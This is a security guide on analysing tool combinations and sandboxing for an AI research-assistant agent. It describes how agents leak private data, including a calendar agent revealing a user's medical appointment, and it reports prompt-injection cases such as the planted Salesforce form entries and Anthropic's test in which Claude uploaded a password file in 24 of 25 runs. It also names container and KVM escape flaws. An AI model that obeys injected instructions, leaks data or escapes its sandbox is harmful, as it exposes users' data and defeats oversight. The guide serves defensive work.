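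Private data may also be untrusted. In 2025, researchers at Noma Security put instructions into a public sales-enquiry form provided by Salesforce, a customer-management software company. The instructions entered the customer records, where Salesforce's agent later read them. If customers typed any of the data in the research assistant's table, the table should be marked "yes" for both private and untrusted data.

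In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) propose that tool suppliers do part of this labelling. MCP's annotations are optional, whereas the proposal would require labels for a tool's capabilities, the confidentiality of its data and the trustworthiness of its output. A label can be "unsure", which might trigger a request for the user's confirmation. Supplier labels would save work, but a company can rely on them only as far as it trusts the supplier. Until someone has checked a tool, the safe assumption is that it has any capability labelled "unsure".

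### Counting the combinations

An agent with n capabilities has 2ⁿ − n − 1 combinations of two or more, which is all 2ⁿ possible sets minus the empty set and the n sets with one member. Five capabilities give 26 combinations, and ten give 1,013. Invariant Labs (2025), a research group that offers a scanner for agents, argues that a security analysis must consider every combination because an agent may choose any of them while it works.

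Examining subsets is useful even though the assistant has all five capabilities at once, because it shows which capabilities a harm needs, and therefore which ones the developers could remove to prevent it. But developers can't write 1,013 careful analyses, so they need a way to find the combinations that deserve attention first. Two simple rules for this have become popular.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

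In June 2025, Willison introduced the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could leak the data. If an agent has all three, an attacker can use prompt injection to steal the private data. Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because he considers 95% a failing grade in web security. He advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid combining all three.

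The trifecta deals only with theft of data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October of that year, covers more. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

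Meta took the name from a 2019 rule for Chromium, the software Google's Chrome browser is built on. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, quotes the rule as allowing at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

The two rules differ mainly in B and C. An agent that reads a web page and then deletes a company's production database falls outside the trifecta because it has stolen nothing, but it has all three of Meta's properties. Meta also gives developers more ways to comply, since they can restrict a property enough to break the attack instead of removing it completely. In Meta's example of an e-mail agent, the developers can accept mail only from trusted senders, deny the agent access to sensitive data, or let it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

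An agent may change its properties during a session. Meta gives the example of an agent that uses the internet first and then loses the ability to communicate before opening internal systems. The research assistant could look up the new import rules, switch off web fetch and e-mail for the rest of the session, and only then open the customer table. A hidden instruction might still be in its context window, but the assistant could not send the table out. It also could not e-mail its summary, so the analyst would have to do that.

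mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security practitioner's commentary on the proposal, welcomes hard limits but finds the properties difficult to apply. An inbox contains both untrusted spam and private messages, and it's hard to separate the two. Meta also suggests filtering a coding agent's data by author, which mbgsec thinks would be very difficult because most code changes carry no signature proving who wrote them.

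mbgsec also asks whether "change state" includes the agent's own stored notes. For the research assistant, the question makes a difference. Suppose it has only the customer table, web search and Python without network access. A stranger's text in a search result could lead it to alter its working copy of the table. If changes to sandbox files count, this combination has all three of Meta's properties. If they don't, it has two and passes.

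When an agent needs all three properties, Meta requires human approval or another reliable check. Meta warns that users may confirm blindly, and one test suggests that most do. Anthropic had 1,053 paid developers work with its programming agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, according to figures Willison reported in August 2026. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was promoting an automatic alternative. Still, developers who rely on human approval to satisfy the Rule of Two should measure how often their own users refuse something dangerous.

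### The 26 combinations

The next table applies the trifecta to the research assistant, using the labels above. A "yes" means the combination includes untrusted content, private data and a way to send data out.

| Combination | How many | Python has no network | Python has open network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two or more capabilities without the customer table | 11 | No | No |
| Table + search | 1 | No | No |
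| Table + e-mail | 1 | No | No |
| Table + Python | 1 | No | Yes |
| Table + Python + search | 1 | No | Yes |
| Table + Python + e-mail | 1 | No | Yes |
| Table + search + e-mail, with or without Python | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Table + fetch, with any or none of the other three | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| **Total with all three properties** | **26 examined** | **10** | **13** |

Opening the sandbox's network adds only three combinations to the total, but one of them is the customer table with Python alone. A program with network access can download a web page and print it, which brings any instructions hidden in the page into the context window. Another program can then send the table to the page's author. In the earlier leak through web fetch, Python and the table, programs were assumed only to send data. If they can also receive it, strangers' text can still reach the assistant after the search and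 fetch tools are removed.

The developers need only one analysis of data theft for each minimal unsafe set, instead of ten or thirteen separate analyses. If Python has no network access, there are two such sets: the table with web fetch, and the table with search and e-mail. Open network access adds a third, the table with Python. A change prevents the theft only if it breaks every set. Removing the table does this, but removing web fetch breaks only one set, because search results can still contain a stranger's instructions and the agent can still send the table out by e-mail.

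The totals depend heavily on the labels. If web search accepts addresses, as Notion's did, it becomes a way to send data out, and the first total rises from 10 to 12. If customers wrote part of the table, the total is also 12, because the table and e-mail are then enough by themselves. With both changes it is 14. If the developers decide instead that web fetch can't carry data out, the total falls to 6. Someone who wants a lower total can get one by changing a label, so the reasons for each label matter more than the total.

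### Web fetch and Python without private data

If the developers remove the customer table, none of the remaining 11 combinations gives an attacker private data to steal. An agent with only web fetch and Python passes both rules as long as its sandbox contains nothing sensitive. This is the simplest combination of web retrieval and code execution, but a stranger's text could still cause several kinds of harm.

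A stranger could use the company's computing power by publishing a page that tells the assistant to run a "calibration" program, which keeps the processor busy until something stops it. This would waste money and delay other work. If the program also had network access, it could mine cryptocurrency and send the proceeds to the stranger.

If the assistant's programs can contact the internet, a stranger could also use them to attack other people by sending spam, guessing passwords or searching other organisations' computers for weaknesses. The traffic would come from the assistant's address, so the company would receive the complaints. Blocking the sandbox's network access stops this, although repeated web fetch requests could still burden someone's site.

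A retrieved script can corrupt the answer even when Python has no network access. Suppose the script that the assistant copied from a trade blog in the earlier example has one wrong tariff number. The script runs without an error, and the analyst receives the wrong list of affected products. An agent with retrieval alone can also repeat a false statement from a blog, but an analyst who would doubt the blog may accept a calculated result, and the final summary may not mention where the script came from.

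Meta acknowledges that the Rule of Two does not protect against less serious results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in an answer. Its diagram of the rule originally labelled every overlap of two properties "safe". Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, objected that an agent exposed to untrusted content can do harm by changing state, even without access to sensitive data. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk".

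Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied to Willison that property B covers every sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. On this reading, an agent without B could still write and communicate, but only with systems that aren't critical to its user's security, such as a tight sandbox. His definition covers the production database, which counts as sensitive. It doesn't fully cover the combination of web fetch and Python, because attacks on strangers and false answers may leave the user's own systems intact.

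The two rules therefore can't replace a separate analysis of this pair. In the closure calculation, the pair was unsafe because the developer had listed "running a stranger's program" as a forbidden outcome. The trifecta covers only the theft of private data, and the Rule of Two is meant to prevent the most serious effects on the user. A team that cares about other outcomes has to list them and look for how they could happen.

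### Two ways to find harmful scenarios

Safety engineers in aviation and other high-risk fields use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to examine how the parts of a system control one another. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that a loss can occur even if every component in a control loop works properly. The method therefore suits an agent whose fetch tool and interpreter have each passed their own tests.

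Applied to web fetch and Python, the analysis might go like this:

1. **Name a loss.** The company stops supplying a customer because it believes a false tariff figure.
2. **Find the hazard**, a state of the system that leads to the loss under bad enough conditions. Here, the assistant reports a figure that depends on unchecked code from the web.
3. **Turn the hazard into a constraint.** The assistant must not report such a figure as established.
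4. **Draw the control structure.** The analyst instructs the model, the model instructs the interpreter, and the printed result goes back to the model.
5. **Look for unsafe control actions.** The model runs a script from a blog without comparing its tariff numbers with the official list.
6. **Trace the causes.** The program finishes without an error, and the model mistakes this for evidence that the figure is correct.

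The rule for turning a hazard into a constraint comes from *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to advanced AI systems. In the example, the last step points to the need for better feedback to the model, perhaps an automatic comparison with the official tariff list, because a program that runs without errors may still be wrong. A search for hidden instructions would miss this remedy.

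Doshi and colleagues adapted the method to agents with tools. They start with the people an agent affects, list what each of them values, and turn each value into a possible loss. Their example is an assistant that can list calendar events, change them and send e-mail. A user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease conflicts with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why, even though nobody has attacked it and each tool has worked as intended.

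The analysis produces two requirements for this agent. It must leave private information out of its messages unless the user allows it, and it must promptly notify the other participants whenever a meeting changes. The second requirement addresses harm from inaction, which neither the trifecta nor the Rule of Two considers. Doshi and colleagues then rewrite both requirements as exact rules about which data may enter an e-mail and which tool call must follow another. A separate program could check such rules before each call, so that enforcement wouldn't depend on the model.

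They tested the idea in Alloy, a tool that searches all possible sequences of events up to a chosen length for one that violates a requirement. It quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the rules were absent, but found none when they were in place. The agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people under the rules. The result is encouraging, but it applies to a small formal model with correct labels, and the team had not yet built the program that would enforce the rules on a real agent.

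Data-flow analysis starts from the tools' code. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) works backwards from "sinks", places in that code that can do serious damage, such as a function that runs a system command or a database query. It traces the sink's input back through the tool, then looks for other tools whose results could supply that input. This search is designed to find too many chains of tools, and a language model removes the ones that make no practical sense before testing begins.

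Invariant Labs uses a related method called toxic flow analysis. It graphs the possible sequences of tool calls, labels the tools by trust, sensitivity and ability to send data out, and then scores the sequences that could break security. The consultancy Thoughtworks calls it a primary technique for finding unsafe data paths in agents, but still placed it in its "Assess" category in April 2026 (*Toxic flow analysis for AI*, 2026). Research by Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) supports the focus on sequences. They found that attackers can redirect an agent's tasks and then collect or corrupt the information that passes between tools.

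For the research assistant, data-flow analysis would quickly find that a fetched page can influence a program and that a program can read the table. It can also cover far more combinations than people can check by hand. But it needs a list of dangerous functions in advance, and a Python tool has to be on that list because its purpose is to execute code. Every path into the tool therefore produces a warning, which alone doesn't distinguish a useful calculation from a stranger's program. Data-flow analysis also has trouble catching the calendar agent's mistake, since e-mailing colleagues about a meeting is a permitted flow and the harm depends on what one sentence reveals.

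STPA handles such cases better, but it takes a lot of skilled work and covers only the losses that someone thought to name. It is sensible to use data-flow analysis to list the paths between tools and STPA to decide which paths could hurt someone, even without an attacker. For an agent with five capabilities, a small team could do both by hand.

Language models can help with this work, but their analysis may also be flawed. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) treats an AI-assisted hazard analysis tool as a safety risk and applies STPA to it. The paper derives 21 principles for the analysis that the tool writes and 8 for the machinery around it, each enforced at a specific point in the software. Part of the supporting evidence comes from a group of models that ran the tool on its own design. This shows some consistency, but models with the same blind spot could agree on an incomplete list.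 A developer can use a model to suggest scenarios, as long as a person who knows the system looks for missing ones.

### What to record for each combination

The team should write a short record for each combination that could cause harm, covering the scenario, the path from untrusted content to the effect, the boundary that stops it, what remains possible, and who owns the problem. If the scenario needs no attacker, the path starts from the model's mistake. According to Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents*, a mistake or a prompt injection can make an agent do anything it could do at its user's request. The team can therefore base each scenario on the worst action the tools allow and ask what would stop it, without guessing how clever an attacker might be.

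These are two possible records for the research assistant:

| | Web fetch + Python, no network | Table + web search + e-mail |
|---|---|---|
| **Scenario** | A blog's script contains a false tariff number, and the assistant reports the wrong products | Hidden text in a search result tells the assistant to mail the customer table to a stranger |
| **Path** | Page, context window, program, printed result, summary | Search result, context window, mail tool, stranger's inbox |
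| **Boundary outside the model** | None yet; the sandbox limits time and memory but can't detect a false number | The mail server refuses addresses outside the company |
| **What remains possible** | A convincing but wrong answer | Mailing the table to the wrong colleague, or leaking data through an image in a message |
| **Owner** | The manager who uses the analysis | The administrator of the mail server |

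OpenAI calls the boundary independent because it has to work even if the model is mistaken or manipulated. An instruction telling the model to ignore hostile pages doesn't qualify. A second model that reviews the first one's actions can recommend human review, but OpenAI says such advisory checks should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically. An empty field is still useful because the owner can see from it that the company is accepting the risk or has work left to do.

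Besides the blast radius, OpenAI uses two terms to judge how serious a record is. The reachable surface is everything the agent can access, do and contact. The maximum completed effect is the most serious result the agent can produce before someone or something else must make an independent decision.

In OpenAI's example, an agent reads customer cases and drafts replies, and a person approves each message before it goes out. The agent's reachable surface is large because it reads sensitive records and prepares messages to outsiders. Approval limits what the agent can send, but it can't undo the agent's access to a record it has already read or stop a leak through another permitted route. If the research assistant needs approval for each e-mail but can fetch pages freely, its maximum completed effect may still be a leak of the whole customer table. A team that analysed only the e-mail tool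 would record a much smaller harm.

### Who should do the analysis

People who ask for an "independent" analysis of a combination may mean one separate from the reviews of single tools. Someone has to examine web fetch and Python together, with scenarios and a conclusion specific to the pair, even if both tools have already passed. The developers can do this themselves, but without a separate task and a named owner, the fetch team and the sandbox team may each assume that the other has covered the problem.

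"Independent" can also mean that people other than the builders do the analysis. This matters because the analysis relies heavily on judgement. The builders know how they intended the customer table to work, and they may label it as trusted without asking whether customers filled in any of the fields. That single label changes the number of dangerous combinations from 10 to 12. An outsider is more likely to ask, and has less reason to hope for a particular answer. But outsiders know less about the system and may miss an obscure setting, so they need the builders' inventory and a chance to ask the builders questions.

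An evaluation can also be less independent when the developer pays for it or chooses the tests. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test "auto mode", a feature of its Claude Code programming agent that decides which actions can proceed without the user's approval. The firm used 72 prompt injection scenarios that it had kept from Anthropic. Willison reported in August 2026 that none of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models. Because Anthropic had not seen the scenarios, this is stronger evidence than a company's test on its own examples. Willison still wanted more independent confirmation, and he doubted that any version of auto mode could stop the malicious package he had imagined.

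If a small company cannot hire an outside firm for each agent, a colleague from another team can review the research assistant's inventory, challenge its labels and try to add a scenario to every record. The reviewer should have the authority to delay the release, because if the builders can overrule the reviewer, a path missing from the analysis may be found but left open. When a tool gains a new action, the reviewer should recheck every combination that includes that tool.

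## Isolating the code that the agent runs

Several answers in the research assistant's inventory depended on the sandbox. For instance, the "no" for whether Python without network access can send data out is correct only if its programs can't get around the network block. Developers use "sandbox" for anything from a few process settings to a separate virtual machine, and these differ greatly in how hard they are to break. The easiest way to compare them is to follow one request from the program to the computer that runs it.

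A program can't open a file, start another program or use the network by itself. It has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls everything on the machine. When the assistant's Python program opens the customer table, it makes an `open` call, and the kernel checks the program's permissions before giving it access to the file. But if an unusual system call triggers a fault in the kernel of the host, the machine that runs the sandbox, the program may gain control of the whole host, whatever its permissions were. The security of each kind of isolation therefore depends on which software handles system calls such as `open`, and on how much of that software has to be free of exploitable faults.

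### Restrictions on an ordinary process

The lightest approach is to run the program as an ordinary process and have the kernel refuse some of its requests. On Linux, seccomp filters system calls, Landlock restricts access to files, and namespaces give a process its own view of resources such as the network and the list of running programs. A call such as `open` still goes directly to the host kernel, which applies these rules and then opens the file or refuses. The boundary holds only if the kernel has no exploitable fault in any call that the rules permit. The developers of gVisor, a competing approach, describe such a program as "only one system call away from host compromise".

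A strict system call filter helps but is hard to write for an agent. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) reports that a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, while a typical installation of Ubuntu, a version of Linux, needs 224. Nobody knows in advance what program the model will write, so the filter has to allow most of the calls that Python and its libraries might use. Blocking the rest is still worthwhile, because research cited in the paper found only 3% of kernel bugs in frequently used code.

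The main attraction of this kind of tool is speed. *Sandlock* (2026), which describes one for agents, argues that containers and virtual machines can impose too much overhead on a Python program that runs for 50 milliseconds. The tool's design goals include starting in under 10 milliseconds, running without administrator rights, and letting the user preview a program's file changes before keeping them.

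macOS has a similar mechanism, Seatbelt, in which the kernel enforces a written policy. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a virtual-machine sandbox for Macs, leaves open whether Seatbelt is weaker than a virtual machine, because the answer depends on the expected attacks and the quality of each implementation.

### Containers

A container, such as one run by Docker, combines these restrictions with its own file tree and with cgroups, the kernel feature that limits processor time and memory. When the program opens `/data/customers.csv`, the host kernel looks up that path in the container's file tree, so the program can't name a file elsewhere on the host. Because the host kernel still handles the call, the isolation depends on that kernel and on the container runtime, the software that sets up the restrictions. The advantage of a container is that nearly all Linux software runs in it unchanged.

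In 2026, a fault known as Copy Fail, which dated from 2017, showed the risk of sharing a kernel. The kernel keeps copies of recently used files in memory, in the page cache. According to the University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026), an ordinary user could write four chosen bytes into the cached copy of any file they could read. An attacker could use this to become root, the account with full control of the machine.

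In *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability*, Stanescu (2026) warned Ubuntu users that the vulnerability might also let a program escape from a container. When the notice appeared on 30 April, there was a public exploit for ordinary hosts but not yet for containers.

InfoQ (2026) reports that the security firm Theori told the kernel's developers about Copy Fail on 23 March. The developers added a fix to the public source code on 1 April, but major distributions began shipping fixed kernels only after the public announcement on 29 April. For four weeks, anyone who studied the kernel's changes could have worked out the fault while most machines remained exposed, even with the latest updates installed. Theori found the fault with AI-assisted analysis, so such faults will probably become easier to find.

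*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) concludes that agents running generated code need stronger isolation than a standard container, because a single kernel flaw is enough to let the code escape. This is sound advice for an agent that also reads the web, since a stranger may have written the code it runs.

### A second kernel in software: gVisor

gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, runs as an ordinary process on the host and reimplements Linux system calls in Go, a language that prevents most memory errors. It never passes a program's call through to the host.

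Some calls end inside the Sentry. If a program requests its own process number, the Sentry looks it up in its own table and returns it without involving the host. Opening the customer table takes more steps:

1. The Sentry intercepts the program's `open` call.
2. It requests the file from the Gofer, a helper process with slightly more rights.
3. The Gofer checks that the sandbox may have the file and supplies an open connection to it.
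4. When the program reads the table, the Sentry makes its own read call to the host and passes the contents back.

The host kernel therefore still carries out some operations, but the program can't choose the exact arguments of the calls that reach it. The Sentry can make only a small set of host calls. To escape, an attacker normally needs one fault in the Sentry and another in the part of the host kernel that those calls can reach. Copy Fail was in a kernel cryptography module that a program under gVisor could not call directly.

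This protection slows some programs much more than others. gVisor's *Performance Guide* explains that pure calculation runs at full speed because the program uses the processor directly. System calls take longer, and so do many file and network operations. Most of the guide's measurements use an older, slower method of intercepting calls, so they overstate the slowdown under the current default.

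Figures from real deployments are more encouraging. Engineers at Ant, the Chinese payments company, tuned gVisor heavily and reported overhead below 1% for 70% of their applications and below 3% for another 25% (gVisor, 2021). *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that sandboxing a healthcare agent added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and 20% to 40% overhead when reading files from start to finish. The model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond, so the agent's users would hardly have noticed the overhead.

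According to gVisor's own promotional page, *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents*, a sandbox starts in milliseconds and returns unused memory to the host. The claim is still plausible because gVisor has no virtual hardware to set up and no full Linux kernel to boot.

Compatibility is the bigger problem. Programs can't use kernel features that the Sentry lacks. When gVisor engineers checked tens of thousands of programming tasks, they had to look for problems such as missing system files, differences in file behaviour, and timing bugs that slower system calls made worse. GPUs also need special care because gVisor passes requests for them to the host's drivers, and a bug in one of those drivers could let code escape the sandbox.

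### Small virtual machines: Firecracker and Kata Containers

A virtual machine has its own complete kernel, the guest kernel, and the processor's hardware isolates the virtual machine from the host. On Linux, KVM, a part of the host kernel, controls this hardware feature. A separate program, the virtual machine monitor, provides the guest with virtual disks and network cards.

When the assistant's program opens the customer table in a virtual machine, the guest kernel handles the `open` call with its own file system. If the contents aren't in memory yet, the guest kernel requests a block from its virtual disk. The processor then switches from the guest to KVM on the host, KVM passes control to the monitor, and the monitor reads the block from a host file. A program that exploits the guest kernel is still inside the virtual machine, and must also exploit a flaw in the monitor, KVM or the hardware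 to get out.

Traditional virtual machine monitors are large. Agache and colleagues counted more than 1.4 million lines of code in QEMU, a widely used one. Firecracker, their alternative at Amazon Web Services (AWS), has about 50,000 lines of Rust, a memory-safe language, though it still relies on KVM's 120,000 lines. Firecracker provides few devices beyond disks, network cards and a serial port. Before the guest starts, a "jailer" restricts Firecracker to 24 system calls and a private directory, so an attacker who takes over the monitor still has only limited access to the host.

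In tests for the 2020 paper, 99% of pre-configured Firecracker virtual machines booted within 146 milliseconds when 50 started at once. A network card added about 20 milliseconds and a standard Ubuntu kernel added 900, so the 146-millisecond figure requires a stripped-down kernel. Firecracker used about 3 MB of extra memory per machine, compared with about 131 MB for QEMU. These figures exclude the guest kernel's memory, which comes out of the machine's allocation.

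The only software Agache and colleagues found that did not run in Firecracker needed specific hardware. Small disk reads ran at about 13,000 a second in Firecracker, compared with more than 340,000 on the host. AWS said in its announcement that Firecracker did not support graphics processors or other accelerators.

Kata Containers packages virtual machines so that they work with ordinary container software. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) notes that Kata containers use more resources and start more slowly than Docker containers. The hosting company Northflank puts the extra start-up time at 150 to 300 milliseconds.

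People disagree about whether a virtual machine is safer than gVisor. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface* ranks gVisor lower because it relies on the host's operating system. But KVM is also part of the host kernel, and gVisor's *Security Model* points out that code emulating a device can be more complicated than a simple system call. Recent faults support treating both as strong but fallible:

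| Public in 2026 | Fault | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 29 April | Copy Fail | Linux kernel: writing to the page cache |
| May | Dirty Frag | Linux kernel: writing to the page cache through two flaws |
| 19 May | PinTheft | Linux kernel: an ordinary user becomes root |
| June | pedit COW | Linux kernel: an ordinary user becomes root |
| June | ITScape | KVM on Arm processors: escape from guest to host |
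| 25 June | DirtyClone | Linux kernel: in the same components as Dirty Frag |
| 6 July | Januscape | KVM on Intel and AMD processors: escape from guest to host |
| August | Zapscape | KVM on Intel and AMD processors: escape from guest to host |

According to The Hacker News (2026), ITScape was the first publicly demonstrated escape of its kind on Arm. Januscape and Zapscape require nested virtualization, which lets a virtual machine run others inside itself. Arnold (2026), in *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available*, advised Ubuntu users to turn nested virtualization off until a fix arrived. Five days after the disclosure, Ubuntu still had no fixed kernel for any release.

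An attacker needs root inside the guest to exploit either Zapscape (The Hacker News, 2026) or Januscape (Arnold). Running the agent's programs without root therefore helps even in a virtual machine. The guest kernel also needs its updates, because a program could use an unpatched Copy Fail to become root and then try Januscape.

Without nested virtualization, a company generally can't run Firecracker inside an ordinary rented cloud machine, but it can run gVisor, which doesn't need virtualization hardware. iximiuz Labs' online course *Running Firecracker Under the Jailer* became unavailable when the training platform disabled nested virtualization because of these faults.

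### Language runtimes such as WebAssembly

WebAssembly is a format for compiled programs that are executed by a runtime. A WebAssembly program can address only its own block of memory and cannot make system calls. To open the customer table, it has to call a function that the runtime's operator has chosen to provide. That function checks the request and makes the `open` call to the host.

The boundary depends on the runtime's compiler, which must enforce the memory rule correctly, and on every function the operator provides. A file function that mishandles a path can expose the whole disk, even if the memory protection is perfect. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) therefore overstates the protection when it claims "bulletproof isolation" from WebAssembly. Timing attacks can also reveal data when a runtime runs programs for several users in one process.

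Compatibility is a serious problem for a general-purpose agent because someone must first compile Python and each native library for WebAssembly. Agache and colleagues rejected language-based isolation for AWS because its customers ran arbitrary Linux programs. WebAssembly suits an agent whose programs use a small, fixed set of functions, and developers of such an agent can combine it with one of the other barriers.

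| Isolation | What must hold | Start-up | Memory | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions | Host kernel | Under 10 ms (*Sandlock*'s goal) | Almost none | Programs fail if they need a blocked call |
| Container | Host kernel, container runtime | Faster than Kata | Less than Kata | Nearly all Linux software |
| gVisor | Sentry, with the host kernel behind it | Milliseconds (the project's claim) | Small, mostly fixed | Some kernel features missing |
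| Firecracker | Processor, KVM, monitor | About 125–150 ms (2020) | About 3 MB plus the guest kernel | Nearly all Linux software, no accelerators |
| Kata Containers | Processor, KVM or similar, monitor | 150–300 ms extra (Northflank) | More than a Docker container | Nearly all Linux software |
| WebAssembly | Runtime and the functions it provides | No kernel to boot | One block per program | Only software compiled for it |

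### The rest of the specification

The choice between gVisor and Firecracker determines how hard it is for a program to break out of the sandbox. Developers also have to decide what the program can reach from inside it, and careless settings can cancel the benefit of strong isolation.

The base image, which holds Python and its libraries, should be read-only so that a program can't alter the tools that later programs use. Programs need a read-only copy of the customer table and one working directory with a size limit. Convenience commands can undermine these restrictions. For example, gVisor's `runsc do`, intended for quick trials, gives the sandbox read access to the host's entire file system by default. If the research assistant used that command, a program could read the host's passwords despite gVisor's second kernel.

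The sandbox should contain no sockets or devices from the host. Programs communicate through sockets, and Docker receives commands through one. A program that can use Docker's socket can reach the host's files without a kernel fault, by starting a new container with the host's disk inside it. The device file `/dev/kvm` lets programs create virtual machines, which would give an attacker access to the code behind Januscape. *Tracekit Box* (2026) takes a strict approach, giving each agent job its own Firecracker machine with only the channels the host has chosen and requiring a separate decision to return each changed file.

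Programs should run as a user without administrator rights. They also need limits on processor use, memory, disk space and the number of processes. The limit on processes is needed because a program that keeps copying itself can stop a machine without using much memory. gVisor relies on the host's cgroups to enforce resource limits. A processor limit only slows an endless loop, so the harness must also stop each program after a fixed time, which would end the "calibration" program from the earlier example.

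Each session should start in a fresh environment and destroy it at the end, so that text saved from a hostile page can't carry over to the next session. A strong isolation boundary doesn't ensure this by itself. AWS Lambda, the service for which Amazon built Firecracker, reuses a virtual machine for many successive runs of the same customer's function, for up to 12 hours. Agache and colleagues illustrate this with a function that adds one to a counter, which keeps rising from one run to the next. Reuse is reasonable for one customer's own code, but an agent may run code from a different stranger each time.

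Two users should never share an environment, even one after the other. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* warns that a sandbox that persists across users can carry contamination from one session to the next.

The operator can keep a few fresh environments ready so that users don't have to wait for one to start. The average number of spares needed equals the rate of new sessions multiplied by the time each takes to start. At eight sessions a second and 125 milliseconds each, one spare is enough. The spares must come from a clean image. gVisor can save a running sandbox and restore it later, but a copy saved after an analyst's session begins would carry that analyst's data into the next session.

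### What isolation can't do

Isolation limits what a program can reach, but it doesn't control what the program does with anything developers have made available to it. If the sandbox holds a customer table, an untrusted program can read every row, print it into the model's context window, or change figures in the working copy. gVisor's developers give the related example of a trusted database, which a sandbox barely protects because the valuable data is already inside the sandbox.

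The mechanisms described here also don't stop the false tariff number, because the script opens only permitted files and stays within its limits. Nor do they stop a program from misusing access it has been given. If the developers place a password for the sales system in the sandbox, a program can use it without escaping, which is why secrets belong outside the sandbox.

These barriers also do not fully stop side-channel attacks, in which one program infers another's data from effects such as timing on a shared processor. Agache and colleagues recommend switching off features that let virtual machines share processor cores or memory pages. The risk matters most to services that run competing customers' programs on one machine.

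### A sandbox for the research assistant

gVisor is a sensible choice for the research assistant. Its programs mostly calculate on one table, so slower system calls cost little, and they need no graphics processor. The developers can run it on a rented cloud machine without nested virtualization, using the default method of intercepting calls, which the project recommends for that setting. This machine should do nothing except run sandboxes. A program that escaped from gVisor would then find only the sessions running at that moment, and not the company's mail server or sales records.

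A standard container would be simpler, but a single kernel flaw would remove its protection, and five such flaws became public between April and June 2026. Firecracker or Kata would be a better choice if the company sold the assistant to other firms or if important libraries failed under gVisor. The company would then need physical machines or a provider that safely offers nested virtualization.

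The developers might start with two processor cores, 2 GB of memory, 1 GB of disk space, 64 processes and 60 seconds per program, and raise a limit if ordinary tasks hit it. They should then test the settings from inside. Each of these attempts should fail:

| Attempt from inside the sandbox | Result if the setting works |
|---|---|
| Write a file into Python's own library directory | The file system is read-only |
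| Change the customer table at its original path | The file is read-only |
| Open a marker file that the developers placed on the host | No such file |
| Connect to Docker's socket, or open `/dev/kvm` | Neither exists |
| Switch to the root account | Permission denied |
| Start 100 processes at once | The attempt stops at the limit of 64 |
| Use 3 GB of memory | The system ends the program, and other sessions continue |
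| Write 2 GB of files | No space left |
| Run an endless loop | The harness stops it after 60 seconds |
| Read a file saved in the previous session | No such file |
| List or stop another user's programs | They are not visible |
| Connect to an address on the internet | The connection fails |

The tests should run through the assistant's own Python tool, because an engineer who opens a sandbox by hand may start it with different settings. An ordinary calculation should succeed in the same session, since a broken Python installation would make every attempt fail and the sandbox would look secure. For the same reason, the developers should compare each error with the expected one.

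One further test, running `dmesg`, should succeed. The command prints the kernel's log, and under gVisor it returns joke messages that the Sentry generates, such as "Digging up root". If it returns anything else, the program may be using the host kernel directly. This can happen without any fault in gVisor, for example when an update to the container software resets the runtime to its default. The developers should therefore repeat all the tests after every update to the host, the container software or gVisor. They also need to check which kernel version is running, because kernel updates take effect only after a restart. The tests can't reveal an undiscovered fault, and a machine can pass all of them while still running a kernel with Copy Fail.

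## Controlling network access, credentials and retrieval

Even if a sandbox perfectly restricts files, processes and memory, a program that can read customer data and open a network connection can send that data to an outsider with an ordinary upload command, without exploiting a kernel flaw. OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, part of the documentation for its Codex programming agent, gives an example in which a user asks Codex to fix a reported bug. The bug report includes a command that supposedly reproduces the bug, but the command also sends the project's latest commit message to an outside server.

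Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) describes a similar test on the company's own staff. In February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine set-up work. The prompt included a step to read a file of cloud passwords, encode it and send it to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The test used a single prompt, so the result isn't a general success rate. Because the instruction came from the user, a filter for hostile web pages would not have caught it. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have worked, such as blocking the upload whatever its purpose and keeping the password file out of reach.

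### Refusing traffic by default

The safest starting point is to refuse all traffic and add exceptions one at a time. The research assistant's Python tool may need no exceptions, since the analyst uploads the table and the base image already contains the libraries. Without network access, however, the analyst has to supply every dataset the tool uses, as with OpenAI's 2023 interpreter.

If a program needs an outside service, its requests should go through a proxy, which checks each request against the developers' rules and forwards or refuses it. The proxy should run outside the sandbox so that the agent's programs can't change its rules. Many programs find their proxy through the `HTTP_PROXY` setting, but a program can ignore this setting and connect directly, so the firewall around the sandbox has to block all connections except those to the proxy.

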